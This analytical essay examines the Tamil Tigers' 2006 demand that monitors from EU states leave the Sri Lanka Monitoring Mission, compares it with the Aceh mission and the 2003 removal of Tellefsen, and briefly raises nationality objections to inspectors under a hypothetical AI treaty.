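# Rejecting ceasefire monitors by nationality: Sri Lanka, Aceh and inspectors under an AI treaty

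## The two missions and the question of who may serve in them

On 21 June 2006 the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, told Norway that ceasefire monitors from Denmark, Finland and Sweden had to leave Sri Lanka. The Tigers were an armed movement fighting for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of the island. The monitors belonged to the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM), an unarmed group from five Nordic countries that had watched the truce between the Tigers and the government since 2002. All three countries belong to the European Union, which had listed the Tigers as a terrorist organisation in May, and the Tigers now questioned the neutrality of monitors from EU states, as Oneindia reported in *LTTE for removal of Denmark, Finland, Sweden members from SLMM* (2006). The demand covered 37 of the mission's 57 monitors. A spokesman said that without them the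 mission "would not be able to function properly," according to Lanka Business Online.

Nine months earlier, another unarmed mission, the Aceh Monitoring Mission (AMM), had started work in Aceh, an Indonesian province at the northern end of Sumatra. The EU led the mission, and its monitors came from EU states, five Southeast Asian states, Norway and Switzerland. Both the Indonesian government and its opponents, the Free Aceh Movement (GAM), accepted them.

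### The two wars

The war in Sri Lanka grew out of a long dispute over the place of the Tamil minority in a state dominated by the Sinhala majority. *Pawns of Peace*, a 2011 evaluation of Norway's peace efforts, recounts that governments signed pacts with Tamil leaders in 1957 and 1965 promising regional powers and official use of the Tamil language, then dropped both under pressure from Sinhala nationalists. Violence escalated in the 1980s. India pushed through an accord in 1987 and sent a peacekeeping force, which ended up fighting the Tigers and left in 1990. Talks in the mid-1990s also failed. By the end of 2001 the government and the Tigers had reached a military stalemate, and on 22 February 2002, with Norway mediating, they concluded the Ceasefire Agreement that created the SLMM. The agreement stopped offensive operations and left each army holding its own ground. It did not settle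 the country's political future, and either side could end it on fourteen days' notice. Open warfare resumed in July 2006, about five weeks after the demand about the monitors. The government formally ended the agreement in January 2008 and defeated the Tigers in 2009.

In Aceh, GAM had fought for independence for almost thirty years, and agreements in 2000 and 2002 had failed to stop the war. Beeck, in *Following the election of the Governor in Aceh* (January 2007), credits the breakthrough partly to the election of a new Indonesian president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, in October 2004, and partly to the tsunami that December, which opened the province to foreign aid and attention. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, mediated. The Helsinki memorandum of 15 August 2005 gave Aceh self-government within Indonesia, the right to its own political parties and 70 per cent of its oil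 and gas revenue. GAM agreed to demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons, while Indonesia withdrew in stages the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside the province. Both sides met the deadline of 31 December 2005.

The SLMM monitored a ceasefire between two armies that kept their weapons, while the AMM monitored two parties as they carried out a settlement on a timetable. Any comparison of how the parties treated their monitors has to allow for this difference.

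### What unarmed monitors do

Roughly a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached worldwide between 1989 and 2018 provided for this kind of monitoring, according to a count cited in Verjee's *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (2025). Verjee, a former adviser to the mediators in South Sudan, also gives the standard explanation of why monitoring should work. Monitors tell outsiders who broke the truce, which makes cheating less attractive, and they help each side check the other's intentions. They can also establish that a shooting was an accident before the other side retaliates. Verjee adds that a party may commit violations because monitors are present, for instance to test what the monitors can detect.

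Slides that the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission prepared in mid-2006 describe its daily work as patrols, inquiries and liaison with the two sides. In one example, from May 2006, monitors went to the scene to find out what had happened after someone attacked shopkeepers in the town of Jaffna who had kept their shops open during a general strike. In another, from April, they went to investigate a mine attack on the navy that also hit a minivan belonging to the charity Caritas.

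Many cases began with a complaint, which a local monitoring committee tried to settle on the spot. Six districts each had a committee, made up of two members chosen by the government, two chosen by the Tigers and a foreign monitor as chair. If the members could not agree, the foreign monitors stepped in. The parties had given the head of mission final authority to interpret the Ceasefire Agreement. According to *Pawns of Peace*, the mission received 13,026 complaints over almost six years and ruled 4,173 of them violations, 3,827 by the Tigers and 346 by the government. These totals are a poor measure of gravity because, as one head of mission pointed out, an air strike counted the same as the recruitment of one child.

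The Sri Lanka mission could not enforce its rulings. In June 2003 it ruled that a new Tiger camp at Manirasakulam, in the north-east, stood on government-controlled territory and had to be removed. The Tigers refused, and they were still refusing in August, when Perera (2003) described the standoff in *Keeping Watch over a Tenuous Ceasefire Far from Easy*. The monitors could only repeat the ruling, complain, and publish, and they were cautious about publishing. By September 2004 the mission had ruled against the Tigers in 1,441 cases of child recruitment but had issued no public statement on the subject, which Human Rights Watch criticised in *The Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission*. One monitor explained the silence by saying, "We are here on the invitation of the parties."

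The monitors, who were unarmed and wore plain clothes with an armlet, depended on the parties for protection and access. The Ceasefire Agreement made the parties responsible for the monitors' security and required them to give monitors immediate access to the site of any alleged violation (USIP, *Agreement on a ceasefire*). A status of mission agreement, which fixes a mission's legal standing, immunities and freedom of movement in the host country, divided responsibility for security by territory. The government would protect the monitors in Sri Lanka generally, and the Tigers promised in writing to protect them in the areas their forces dominated (PA-X, *Status of Mission Agreement*, 2002). Until 2006 the monitors had no helmets, protective vests or shelters, because the mission's leaders believed that the mission was over if monitors needed them.

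That arrangement gave each party leverage over the mission that did not depend on any right to object. In July 2006 a Swedish envoy said, in The Daily Star's *LTTE ultimatum may push monitors out* (2006), "If they can't guarantee their safety, it means they cannot accept us." The mission had no boats and sent its monitors to sea on navy vessels. Earlier that year, in a clash with the Tigers' naval wing, one such vessel came under repeated fire for half an hour with a monitor on board. Höglund and Wennerström (2015), in *When the Going Gets Tough*, surveyed and interviewed SLMM monitors and concluded that such a mission can strengthen a peace process that is moving forward, but loses most of its use once relations between the parties deteriorate. If that is right, some of what happened to the SLMM after June 2006 would have happened even with all 57 monitors in place.

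### How each mission was built

The SLMM's mandate was to inquire into any violation of the Ceasefire Agreement. The agreement restricted troop movements, but it also committed the parties to stop torture, abduction, extortion and harassment of civilians, and most of the violations the mission found were of this second kind. Norway mediated between the parties, appointed the head of mission subject to their acceptance, and received the mission's reports. It was also the largest of the contributing states, whose nationals served in the mission, along with Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. No council of the parties or of the contributing states oversaw the head of mission, and some heads came to see this as a defect. In June 2006 the head was Ulf Henricsson, a retired Swedish general, so the Tigers' demand applied to him as well as to monitors under him.

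The Sri Lanka mission was always small, peaking at about 60 members. It deployed in March 2002 with 23 people and, as Human Rights Watch noted, had 47 by April 2003. According to the slides from 2006, it had 59 monitors, but only about 40 were present at any one time because of leave and other absences. The monitors covered six districts, two naval stations and a headquarters in Colombo. Norway and Iceland, the two contributing states outside the EU, supplied 20 of the 57 monitors serving in June 2006, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Colombo, *Norwegians Running Out of Steam, EU Monitors to Leave in 30 Days* (2006).

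The AMM had more tasks but operated for less time. It monitored the end of hostilities, collected and destroyed GAM's weapons, and checked that the outside troops and police left. It also monitored the return of fighters to civilian life, the human rights situation and the passage of Aceh's new self-government law. It could rule on disputed amnesty cases and alleged violations of the memorandum, and its head, Pieter Feith, a Dutch diplomat working for the EU, settled disputes in dialogue with the parties. Both sides met regularly under the mission's auspices in a Commission on Security Arrangements. The five Southeast Asian contributors, all members of the regional association ASEAN, were Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. The first mandate ran for six months, and the parties asked for three extensions, which carried the mission to 15 December 2006.

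Published figures for the size of the Aceh mission range from about 80 monitors to 240. Beeck gives 240 for 15 September 2005, the day of the formal launch. Ten district offices with ten to twelve monitors each account for only half of these, and the rest presumably worked at headquarters and in the mobile teams that destroyed weapons. The mission shrank once the fighters had disarmed and the troops had gone, and for its last three months it had 36 monitors and no district offices. The figure of 80 comes from Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, a University of Notre Dame database entry that cites an EU paper from the day the mission closed. The entry gives no date for the number, which cannot be the closing strength. It may describe the reduced mission of early 2006, or the interim team that the EU and ASEAN sent in August 2005 to cover the month before the launch.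 The launch figure is the better one to compare with the SLMM's 57, because the mission began its disarmament work at that strength.

### Objecting to a person, objecting to a passport

The Tigers' demand of June 2006 was a nationality objection, meaning a party's refusal of all monitors from a given state or group of states, whatever those monitors have done. A personal objection is the refusal of one named monitor, and Sri Lanka had a clear case of this in 2003. Under an agreed procedure, the navy told the SLMM about a suspicious ship on its radar. The mission asked the Tigers whether the ship was theirs. They said no, and the ship turned round and vanished. The navy and the president, Chandrika Kumaratunga, were furious, and in October the head of mission, Tryggve Tellefsen, a Norwegian, went home. Norwegians continued to lead the mission for more than two years after he left.

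Objections to a person and objections to a nationality can be hard to separate, because a complaint about one monitor's conduct may have other motives. *Pawns of Peace* attributes Tellefsen's removal partly to the president's political dislike of the whole mission. But a contributing state can answer a personal objection by sending someone else, whereas Denmark could not have answered the Tigers' objection by sending another Dane or by changing how its monitors behaved. The personal objection removed one person from the mission, and the Tigers' objection removed almost two thirds of it. A party can also raise a nationality objection early, while it is still bargaining over which states will contribute, so that nobody has to leave. *Pawns of Peace* records that both parties in Sri Lanka did this in 2002, when they opposed the involvement of any EU member before Norway managed to broaden the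 mission to the five Nordic countries.

Consent to a mission must also be distinguished from consent to its members. The Daily Star's *Tigers recommit to truce, safety of monitors* (2006) reports that on 20 June 2006, the day before the demand, the head of the Tigers' peace secretariat, S. Puleedevan, said that the Tigers stood by the ceasefire and were giving the monitors "diplomatic immunity and protection". Lanka Business Online's *Tigers support peace drive, doubts over European monitors* (2006) reports that he told another news agency the same day that the future of the monitors from EU states was a matter for the next day's meeting with Norway. These statements are compatible only if the two kinds of consent are separate. The Tigers continued to consent to the mission but withdrew their consent to many of its members.

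Rejecting monitors may not be fully separate from rejecting monitoring, since a party that accepts monitoring in principle but turns away most of the monitors has not accepted very much. Still, the political consequences differ. When the government gave notice in January 2008, it withdrew consent to monitoring altogether. The Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission explained in *To the people of Sri Lanka; Thank you and farewell!* (2008) that the end of the ceasefire meant the end of the mission, and everyone left, including the Norwegians and Icelanders. To get that result, the government had to end the truce publicly, whereas the Tigers could lose 37 monitors in June 2006 and still say that they supported the truce.

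The parties to a treaty on artificial intelligence could face the same choice. Suppose the United States and China agreed to inspections of AI data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run their most capable models. The inspectors would need visas, safe passage and entry to the buildings, which only the host government could provide. Could either country accept the inspections but reject some inspectors because of their nationality?

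## The Tamil Tigers' case for removing monitors from EU states

### From the first warning to the 1 September deadline

By the time the Tigers asked for the monitors' removal, they had been in dispute with the EU for nine months. In August 2005 a suspected Tiger sniper killed Sri Lanka's foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar. On 27 September the EU announced that its member states would no longer receive Tiger delegations and that it was considering formally listing the Tigers as a terrorist group. A diplomat said in The Daily Star's *EU mulls banning Tigers* (2005) that they "could face a ban any time". S. P. Thamilselvan, who led the Tigers' political wing and usually represented them to diplomats, called the announcement "lopsided". In an interview in Sunday Observer's *EU declaration* (2005), he complained that it denied the Tamil side "a respectable and symmetric position at the talks",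 but he did not mention the monitors.

According to *Pawns of Peace*, Norway's foreign ministry concluded that autumn that an EU ban on the Tamil Tigers would impair Norway's role as mediator. The ministry also planned to look for more contributing states and for a head of mission who was not Norwegian. The post went to Henricsson, a Swede, so a citizen of an EU state was running the mission when the EU banned the Tigers.

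Senanayake's *EU ban won't affect SLMM activities* reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the last EU members to accept the case for listing the Tigers, because they worried about the effect on their monitors' work. They gave way in mid-May 2006. On 28 May, The Sunday Times' *Govt, LTTE coy to talk in Oslo* reported, citing Tiger sources, that the leadership had already decided to urge the immediate withdrawal of monitors from the three countries if the EU went ahead. The EU listed the Tigers the next day.

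Norway had invited both sides to Oslo for 8 and 9 June. The Tigers agreed to come, but only to talk about the monitors. On the first morning they refused to sit down with the government's delegation, which was led by an official and included no minister. The government's team walked out. The Tigers stayed for meetings with the Norwegians and with Henricsson, and confirmed that they would not accept monitors from the three countries. Norway asked them to reconsider and sent both sides five written questions about their commitment to the truce and the mission.

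On 21 June the Norwegian ambassador, Hans Brattskar, travelled to Kilinochchi, the northern town where the Tigers had their headquarters, to argue for keeping the mission as it was. Thamilselvan told him that the "leadership had decided," according to the US Embassy in Colombo, which reported Brattskar's account to Washington. Brattskar then asked for six months, the time Norway thought it needed to replace 37 people. Thamilselvan gave him one month from 28 June, when the Nordic governments were due to discuss the mission.

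The Tigers later moved the deadline to 1 September. Thamilselvan explained in The Daily Star's *Truce monitors asked to quit SL by Sept 1* (2006) that Norway had told him nobody in Europe could take concrete action in July because of the holidays. The new deadline still gave Norway only ten weeks from the Kilinochchi meeting, less than half the time Brattskar had asked for. A Swedish envoy tried to change the Tigers' minds in July and a Norwegian envoy tried in August, but neither succeeded.

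### What the Tigers argued

Thamilselvan objected to the Danish, Finnish and Swedish monitors because of the ban, and did not accuse them of doing their jobs badly. In Oslo he thanked them for their "tireless efforts", as TamilNet, a news site sympathetic to the Tigers, paraphrased him in a report reprinted in Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *The Oslo Talks* (2006). He added that the Tigers had no objection to talking to them, only to their "adjudicating critical matters on the ground." In remarks published in Tamilnation's *LTTE continues dialogue with Norwegian Minister, SLMM Head* (2006), he said that ceasefire monitoring required a "scrupulous commitment to neutrality" in the conflict, which the ban had compromised. By July he was blunter, telling the news agency AFP that a monitor from a country that had taken part in the ban "cannot be defined as a neutral person."

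The Tigers also issued a long declaration on 9 June, the Oslo communiqué, which is mostly a history of Tamil grievances. In the few lines about the monitors, the Tigers wrote that they had always accepted the people Norway nominated, but that the EU's action had created "serious apprehension" about the impartiality of monitors from EU states, "or at least a perception of the lack of impartiality". They added a version of the legal maxim: "Justice must not only be done but also seem to be done".

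Nobody among the Tigers laid the case out step by step, but it comes to this:

1. A state that lists one party to a conflict as terrorist has taken a side in that conflict.
2. A monitor carries the stance of the state that sends them.
3. A party need not accept monitors whom it cannot trust to be neutral.

If all three premises are true, the Tigers did not have to accept monitors from Denmark, Finland or Sweden.

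Norway stated the Tigers' objection more precisely than the Tigers did. Its statement of 8 June, printed in full in Tamilnation's *Norway sends 5 point questionaire to Sri Lanka, and LTTE* (2006), described the unacceptable monitors as those from states that had listed the Tigers "separately or by membership in international organisations". On this wording, a monitor's nationality matters only because of what their state has done. The rule would also have excluded Americans, whose government had listed the Tigers in 1997, and Canadians, whose government had done so in April 2006, but not the Swiss. A state could also become acceptable again. The Daily Star reported that Thamilselvan told Reuters in July that the Tigers would review their position once the EU took them off its list.

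The rule's reference to international organisations made it harsh on Sweden, which had doubts about the listing but could have removed the Tigers' objection only by persuading the whole EU to reverse itself. Norway, the mediator, was not an EU member but aligned itself with the EU's terrorist list until January 2006. If it had still been doing so in May, the Tigers' rule would have covered Norway as well.

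### Does a listing take sides?

A listing has legal as well as symbolic force. The EU froze the Tigers' assets, forbade anyone to provide them with funds or financial services, and provided for police and judicial cooperation between its members, according to the declaration in Sunday Observer's *EU measures to combat terrorism* (2006). In the same declaration, the EU also criticised the government at some length. It blamed the upsurge in violence on others besides the Tigers, noted reports of extrajudicial killings, and stood by all of the SLMM's findings. But it imposed sanctions only on the Tigers, a difference Thamilselvan pointed out to AFP. The Swedish envoy Anders Oljelund thought the demand unreasonable but accepted that the Tigers saw the listing as a ban on their whole organisation. "They don't see that there is any balance," he told Reuters.

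Norway's conduct gave the Tigers their best evidence. When Norway dropped the EU list in January, the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway’s cooperation with the EU on the fight against terrorism* (2006) explained that staying aligned "could cause difficulties for Norway in its role as neutral facilitator." If backing the list could cause difficulties for a mediator, it is fair to ask why it would not also cause them for monitors whose governments backed it.

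The ministry's reasoning does not fully support the Tigers' case, though. The ministry was concerned that a mediator that has listed a party may find it hard to meet that party. The EU's listing did not make it hard for the monitors to meet the Tigers. Henricsson met them in Oslo eleven days after the listing, and Oljelund, an official of a listing state, travelled to Kilinochchi to see them in July. The EU had also said that it would keep talking to the Tigers where this might help the peace process.

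The word "side" is also a problem, because a government can condemn how one party fights without wanting the other to win. The EU said that it had listed the Tigers for their actions, after several warnings. The SLMM itself had ruled against the Tigers far more often than against the government, and if ruling against a party made someone partisan, no monitor could have stayed. The Tigers needed a narrower claim, that a state gives up its neutrality when it penalises a party as a whole, outside the procedures that both parties have accepted. That claim is plausible, and does not depend on whether the Tigers deserved the listing. The listing also seems to have encouraged the government. According to EUobserver, Henricsson said afterwards that the government thought it had "carte blanche" to take on the Tigers.

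So a weaker form of the first premise holds. EU member states could no longer claim to treat the two parties alike, though the EU had not joined the government's war.

### Did the monitors carry their governments' views?

Erik Solheim, the Norwegian minister who had brokered the ceasefire, replied to the Tigers that individual monitors represented the mission and not their home countries, according to an Associated Press report reprinted beneath TamilNet's *Undue emphasis on direct talks sidelined key issues* (2006). The website Tamilnation, which supported the Tamil cause, published a strong reply to him on the same page. It argued that monitors who join an international mission remain citizens of their own countries, must obey those countries' laws, and are chosen with a say from their governments. A Dane in the SLMM would therefore have a conflict of interest between the duties of a monitor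 and the duties of a loyal citizen, because Denmark had agreed to freeze the Tigers' assets.

The Tigers' argument had some basis, because the listing put legal limits on people from EU states. An official told Senanayake that EU members would have a problem with any direct contact with funds linked to the Tigers, and that dealings with the Tamil Rehabilitation Organization, a charity, would become difficult. These limits could have seriously hindered an aid worker, but it is hard to see how they would have affected a monitor investigating an alleged violation. The EU's declaration contained no instruction for a Finnish monitor to decide such a case differently.

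The Tigers never named a monitor whose conduct had changed after 29 May, and the mission's published findings suggest that none had. Henricsson signed a report dated 4 June on how far the parties had kept the promises they made in Geneva in February. He named the Tigers as the most likely perpetrators of a long run of attacks on soldiers and police, but he also expressed serious doubts about the government's ability to maintain law and order. According to The Sunday Times' *No way to treat Oslo*, the government was so angry that it threatened to stay away from Oslo if the mission published the report beforehand, and to walk out if anyone tabled it there. On 29 August, three days before the deadline, the mission held the government responsible for the killing of seventeen Sri Lankan employees of a French charity.

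The June report is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covered events only up to 28 May and the mission must have prepared much of it before the listing. The August ruling does not have this weakness. But both documents came from the top of the mission, so they don't show how monitors in district offices handled complaints from Tamils after the listing.

Henricsson is the clearest counterexample to the second premise, because he publicly attacked his own government's policy rather than adopting its position. In April he sent the EU a memo warning that a ban would lead to more violence. In August he complained that officials had not read it carefully and that the decision had been made "in the cafes of Brussels", according to Lanka Business Online's *Departing ceasefire monitor chief slams EU in gloomy Sri Lanka outlook*.

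The communiqué's phrase about perception gave the Tigers a fallback argument. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case about it, even if the judge would be perfectly fair, and people can object before there is a biased verdict. By the same reasoning, the monitors' good conduct did not answer the Tigers' objection. But the Danish monitors did not make Danish foreign policy, and the comparison works only if a citizen's tie to a government is as strong as an owner's tie to an investment. The tie might be that strong for a serving officer on loan from a national army. It was much weaker for a retired general who disagreed with the policy, yet the Tigers' rule treated both the same way.

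### Is distrust enough?

The third premise is almost obviously true as a description of how unarmed monitoring works. Nobody can enforce the monitors' rulings, so the rulings are useful only if both parties think they are honest. A monitor whom one party regards as an enemy agent will get poor access and settle few complaints.

A right to remove monitors whenever a party distrusts them would be far too broad. In June 2006 the government also distrusted Henricsson, because of his report. If distrust were enough, either side could have sent the Swedes home, for opposite reasons, and only monitors who had never ruled against anyone would have been safe from removal. The right needs a limit, perhaps that the distrust must rest on something an outsider can check. The Tigers could partly meet that condition because the EU listing was a public act, which made their objection more respectable than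 a complaint about an unwelcome ruling. They still had to show that the listing was evidence about the monitors.

### The ruling on the sea

The Tigers did have a ruling to complain about. On 11 May, eighteen days before the listing, their naval wing, the Sea Tigers, attacked a navy convoy that had monitors on board. The mission declared that the sea around Sri Lanka was government-controlled and added, "The LTTE has therefore no rights at sea." It demanded that the Tigers stop all naval activity (TamilNet, *LTTE has no rights at sea*, 2006). According to *Pawns of Peace*, Henricsson made the ruling on the spur of the moment, on the road between two towns, after hearing that his monitors were under attack.

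Thamilselvan wrote to him the same day in a letter reproduced in TamilNet's *LTTE Refutes SLMM's Controversial Statement re Sea Rights* (2006). He quoted the mission's own statement of April 2003, which had recognised the Sea Tigers as a "De Facto Naval Unit" with a right to train in designated areas. He added that the Tigers had repeatedly asked the monitors to stay off navy vessels, first in writing on 18 April, and said he was "shocked and disappointed by the partiality demonstrated by the SLMM." The complaint had some merit, because a right to train in designated areas is hard to reconcile with a ruling that the Tigers had no rights at sea. But Henricsson made that ruling before the EU listed the Tigers, so their best evidence of bias in a monitor from an EU state cannot show that the listing made anyone biased.

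This may show why the Tigers wanted Henricsson, the head of mission, gone. They moved fighters and supplies by sea, and the head of their naval wing threatened war against anyone who tried to stop them, according to Lanka Business Online's *Tamil Tigers dismiss calls to end navy operations* (2006). Oneindia's *Do you stand by truce?* (2006) reports that Norway pointed out in June that excluding monitors from EU states would also remove Henricsson. A wish to be rid of him would not refute the Tigers' argument, which should be judged on its premises, but it would change what Norway could usefully have offered. If the Tigers were worried about neutrality, new monitors from states that had not listed them would have satisfied them. If they objected to Henricsson, they would have wanted a new head of mission, and if they wanted to punish the EU, they would have accepted only delisting.

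Several facts suggest that the sea ruling was not the main motive. Henricsson had warned on 18 April, more than three weeks before the ruling, that a listing would have immediate negative consequences for the mission. If the Tigers had wanted only to remove the head of mission, they could have raised a personal objection, as the president's side had done with Tellefsen in 2003. The Tigers also kept pressing for the removal of monitors from EU states after they had gained something at sea. Thamilselvan told reporters on 9 June that the mission would not monitor the sea until the parties had resolved their dispute.

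None of this is decisive. Objecting to Henricsson personally would have looked like revenge for a ruling, whereas the listing gave the Tigers a reason that diplomats had to take seriously.

The main evidence that the Tigers meant to punish the EU is Thamilselvan's remark that they would reconsider only after a delisting. The remark sounds like bargaining over the monitors, but he would have had to say the same if he sincerely believed his own argument, which implied that only a delisting could restore the monitors' neutrality.

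The Tigers' timetable is harder to defend. They said they wanted the mission reconstituted and would welcome more monitors from Nordic countries outside the EU, but they refused to give Norway the six months it said it needed to find replacements. According to Oneindia, Thamilselvan said only that it was difficult to wait so long. A party that valued the mission but doubted some of its monitors might have let them stay on under restrictions. It could, for instance, have asked to keep them out of rulings, the only part of their work that Thamilselvan had objected to in Oslo. There is no sign that the Tigers proposed this. Their haste suggests that they were at least willing to see the mission shrink, though around the end of 2006, when they were losing ground in the east, they joined the government in asking Norway for more monitors.

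The Tigers' concern with equal status explains more of the record than the sea ruling or a wish for revenge. In September 2005, long before Henricsson's ruling, Thamilselvan had complained about losing a "symmetric position". In the Oslo communiqué the Tigers described themselves as a de facto state and insisted that the Ceasefire Agreement gave both parties equal rights. The listing and the ruling both implied that they were not the government's equal, and refusing to be judged by citizens of the listing states was a way of rejecting that lower status. This reading is an inference from public statements, most of them by one man speaking to journalists and diplomats.

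The decision came from above him, and no account of how the leadership reached it has emerged. *Pawns of Peace* could not include their explanation, because the senior leaders were dead by 2010, when its interviews began. The dates show that the Tigers had tied their demand to the listing before the EU acted, so they did not make up the connection afterwards. The surviving evidence cannot settle whether they would have made the same demand if Henricsson had never issued his ruling on the sea.

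## The case against the demand, and why the Nordic governments left anyway

The Tigers had signed an agreement that covered who would monitor the truce. Their opponents argued that one signatory could not change the agreement alone, whatever its motives.

### What the agreements allowed

Five clauses of the Ceasefire Agreement, in the text that USIP reproduces, bear on the demand:

- Under Article 3.2, Norway appoints the head of mission, subject to "acceptance by the Parties".
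- Under Article 3.5, the mission consists of "representatives from Nordic countries".
- Article 3.9 makes the parties responsible for protecting all members of the mission.
- Article 4.3 allows amendments only by mutual agreement.
- Article 4.4 allows either party to end the agreement on fourteen days' notice.

Only Article 3.2 gave the parties a say over individuals, and it required their acceptance for one post, the head of mission. The drafters could have required it for ordinary monitors too, but they did not. So the Tigers had at most an arguable right to object to Henricsson. Even that is uncertain, because Norway had consulted both parties before it chose him, according to ReliefWeb's *The Norwegian Government appoints new Head of Mission* (2006), and the clause does not settle whether a party can later withdraw its acceptance.

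Article 3.5 did not help the Tigers much. It didn't name the five Nordic states or require all of them to take part, so a mission of Norwegians and Icelanders would have satisfied it. But a mission that included Danes also satisfied it, and it was up to Norway to choose between them. As long as Danes served on the mission, Article 3.9 required the Tigers to protect them, and Article 3.10 required the Tigers to give them immediate access to the site of any alleged violation.

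The status of mission agreement of March 2002 also counts against the demand. In it Norway agreed to recruit members "from among citizens of the Nordic countries", according to PA-X. Only Norway and the government were parties to the agreement, but the Tigers promised in writing to implement all of it. It gave the monitors the same immunities as diplomats. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host state can expel a diplomat without giving a reason. A lawyer for the government might have argued that it could expel a monitor in the same way, although the agreement borrowed only the convention's immunities and privileges. The Tigers could not have made even this argument, because no country recognised them as a state.

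The Tigers' best argument is that Article 4.4 let a party end the whole agreement on fourteen days' notice, so a party could also take the much smaller step of sending three of the five countries home. This is sound as a bargaining position but weak as law. The Tigers could end the agreement, but if they kept it, they had to keep Article 3.9 too. Similarly, a tenant who may give a month's notice may not stay in the flat and stop paying part of the rent.

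So the Tigers had no right to exclude Denmark, Finland and Sweden, though Norway could grant the demand without breaking the agreement. The three states could also leave whenever they liked, because they had signed neither document and nothing in either obliged them to keep sending monitors.

### Norway's two readings

Norway seemed to change its mind within two weeks about whether the Tigers' demand required an amendment. On 8 June, it wrote to President Mahinda Rajapaksa and the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, asking whether they would accept amendments to Article 3.5. On 22 June, according to the US Embassy in Colombo, Ambassador Brattskar told fellow diplomats that no amendment was needed, because members only had to come from Nordic countries. He added that the two sides had agreed on which countries in discussions after they signed.

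These positions conflict less than they seem to. Removing 37 monitors needed no amendment, but replacing them with people from outside the Nordic region did, and Norway had asked about keeping the mission "at its current operational levels". According to a US cable published as Aftenposten's *Sri Lanka Talks Disintegrate in Oslo* (2006), Norway's special envoy, Jon Hanssen-Bauer, told foreign diplomats in Oslo on 12 June that Norway and Iceland could not do the work alone. He said the parties had to accept a smaller mission or let other countries in.

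If any change of membership needed an amendment, the government in Colombo could block it under Article 4.3. On Brattskar's reading, the government could block only the replacements, and the Tigers could shrink the mission without its consent.

Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka*, a statement from August 2006, leans towards the stricter view. It points out that modifications needed both parties' consent, and that the three states had apparently agreed to go "without agreement from the Sri Lankan government". The wording of Article 3.5 does not support treating their departure as a modification. Brattskar's remark about the later discussions gives the view some support, because if the parties had agreed on the five countries, the Tigers were going back on a shared understanding. But that understanding could not have obliged Denmark to stay.

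### The five questions and the replies

The question about Article 3.5 was the fourth of five in Norway's letters, which Tamilnation prints in full. Norway asked whether the parties:

1. stood by the Ceasefire Agreement;
2. wanted the mission to continue under Norwegian leadership and with diplomatic immunity;
3. could guarantee the security of all monitors, employees and property in all situations;
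4. would accept amendments to Article 3.5 so that the mission could keep its strength;
5. would, in that case, guarantee the security of the current monitors during a transition of six months.

Norway wanted answers by 20 June, and both sides told it that they would honour the truce. The Tigers also accepted Norway's role. Puleedevan went beyond his general promise of protection and offered "a 100 per cent security guarantee", NZ Herald reported. He also said that paramilitary groups working with the army might attack the monitors, and he declined to comment on the demand that monitors from EU states leave.

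A full yes to the third question would have solved the problem, because "all monitors" included the Danes, Finns and Swedes. The Tigers gave a general guarantee and the next day demanded the departure of 37 monitors it should have covered.

The government was evasive on the fourth question. Its media minister, Anura Yapa, called the Tigers' demand "totally unreasonable", but when reporters asked about amending the truce, he said only that there had been "no discussions on this issue" (Lanka Business Online, *Government non-committal on amending Sri Lankan truce*, 2006).

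The government and the Tigers disagreed openly about how long the transition should last. Lanka Business Online's *Tigers’ demand on EU truce monitors ‘impractical’* (2006) reported that the government's peace secretariat backed Norway's six months and called the Tigers' one month "highly impractical". In Oslo, the Tigers had said they would give Norway the time it requested for a final withdrawal, according to The Irish Times' *Tamil Tigers say truce still intact*, but they had dropped that position by the time Brattskar reached Kilinochchi.

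### The removal of Tellefsen in 2003

President Kumaratunga's case against Tellefsen was much closer to what the agreement allowed. The trouble began on 16 October 2003, when a monitor on a navy gunboat told headquarters by satellite phone about the hunt for the ship that then vanished. Tellefsen admitted that asking the Tigers about it had been a mistake. He told the US ambassador that his duty officer had not briefed him in time, according to a US cable in Daily Mirror's *President demands removal of chief monitor* (2011). But The Sunday Times' *Navy chief gets tough on SLMM issue* reports that he told a defence ministry meeting that he had telephoned the Tigers himself.

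A week after the incident, the president wrote to Norway's prime minister and asked Norway to remove Tellefsen at once. She cited the ship and said she now had "serious doubts about his impartiality". She did not complain about any other monitor or about Norwegians in general. Her office said a "speedy replacement" was "all that is required", according to OODA Loop.

Her legal position also had problems. In the letter she relied on her powers under Sri Lanka's constitution and did not mention Article 3.2. The prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, had concluded the Ceasefire Agreement, and his government balked at her request, so it is unclear whether "the party" had withdrawn its acceptance. She also used her position as commander-in-chief to apply pressure, telling the heads of the army, navy and air force to take no advice or instructions from Tellefsen. He flew to Oslo the following Wednesday,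 and Norway replaced him.

Like the Tigers, the president got her way partly by withholding cooperation. But she objected to the man who held the only post the agreement gave her side a say over, and she could cite an error he had admitted.

### The government, Sweden's envoy and the head of mission

In 2006 the government mainly complained that the three countries were rewarding a threat. Its defence spokesman, Keheliya Rambukwella, called the Finnish and Danish decisions "a bad precedent" that would give in to terrorism, according to the Sunday Observer (2006). This worry is serious. If governments that list an armed group lose the chance to monitor it, they may hesitate to list such groups, and the groups will learn that they can choose their monitors.

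Rambukwella himself undercut the argument when he said that other countries could fill the vacancies after consultation with the Tigers and Norway. He told The Sunday Times (*Et tu Danes?*) that some Asian countries, which he would not name, were willing to help. Replacing monitors because the Tigers had rejected their governments was the precedent he was complaining about.

The government was also defending monitors it did not trust. According to Lanka Business Online's *Sri Lanka attacks peace monitors over truce report* (2006), on 9 June it had accused the mission of partiality and Henricsson of inciting violence. Around the same time it summoned Sweden's ambassador, who had warned in a speech that Sweden might reconsider its aid, according to The Sunday Times. Yet it still wanted the Swedes to stay, perhaps out of restraint, or perhaps because it saw that the demand was making the Tigers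 look unreasonable abroad.

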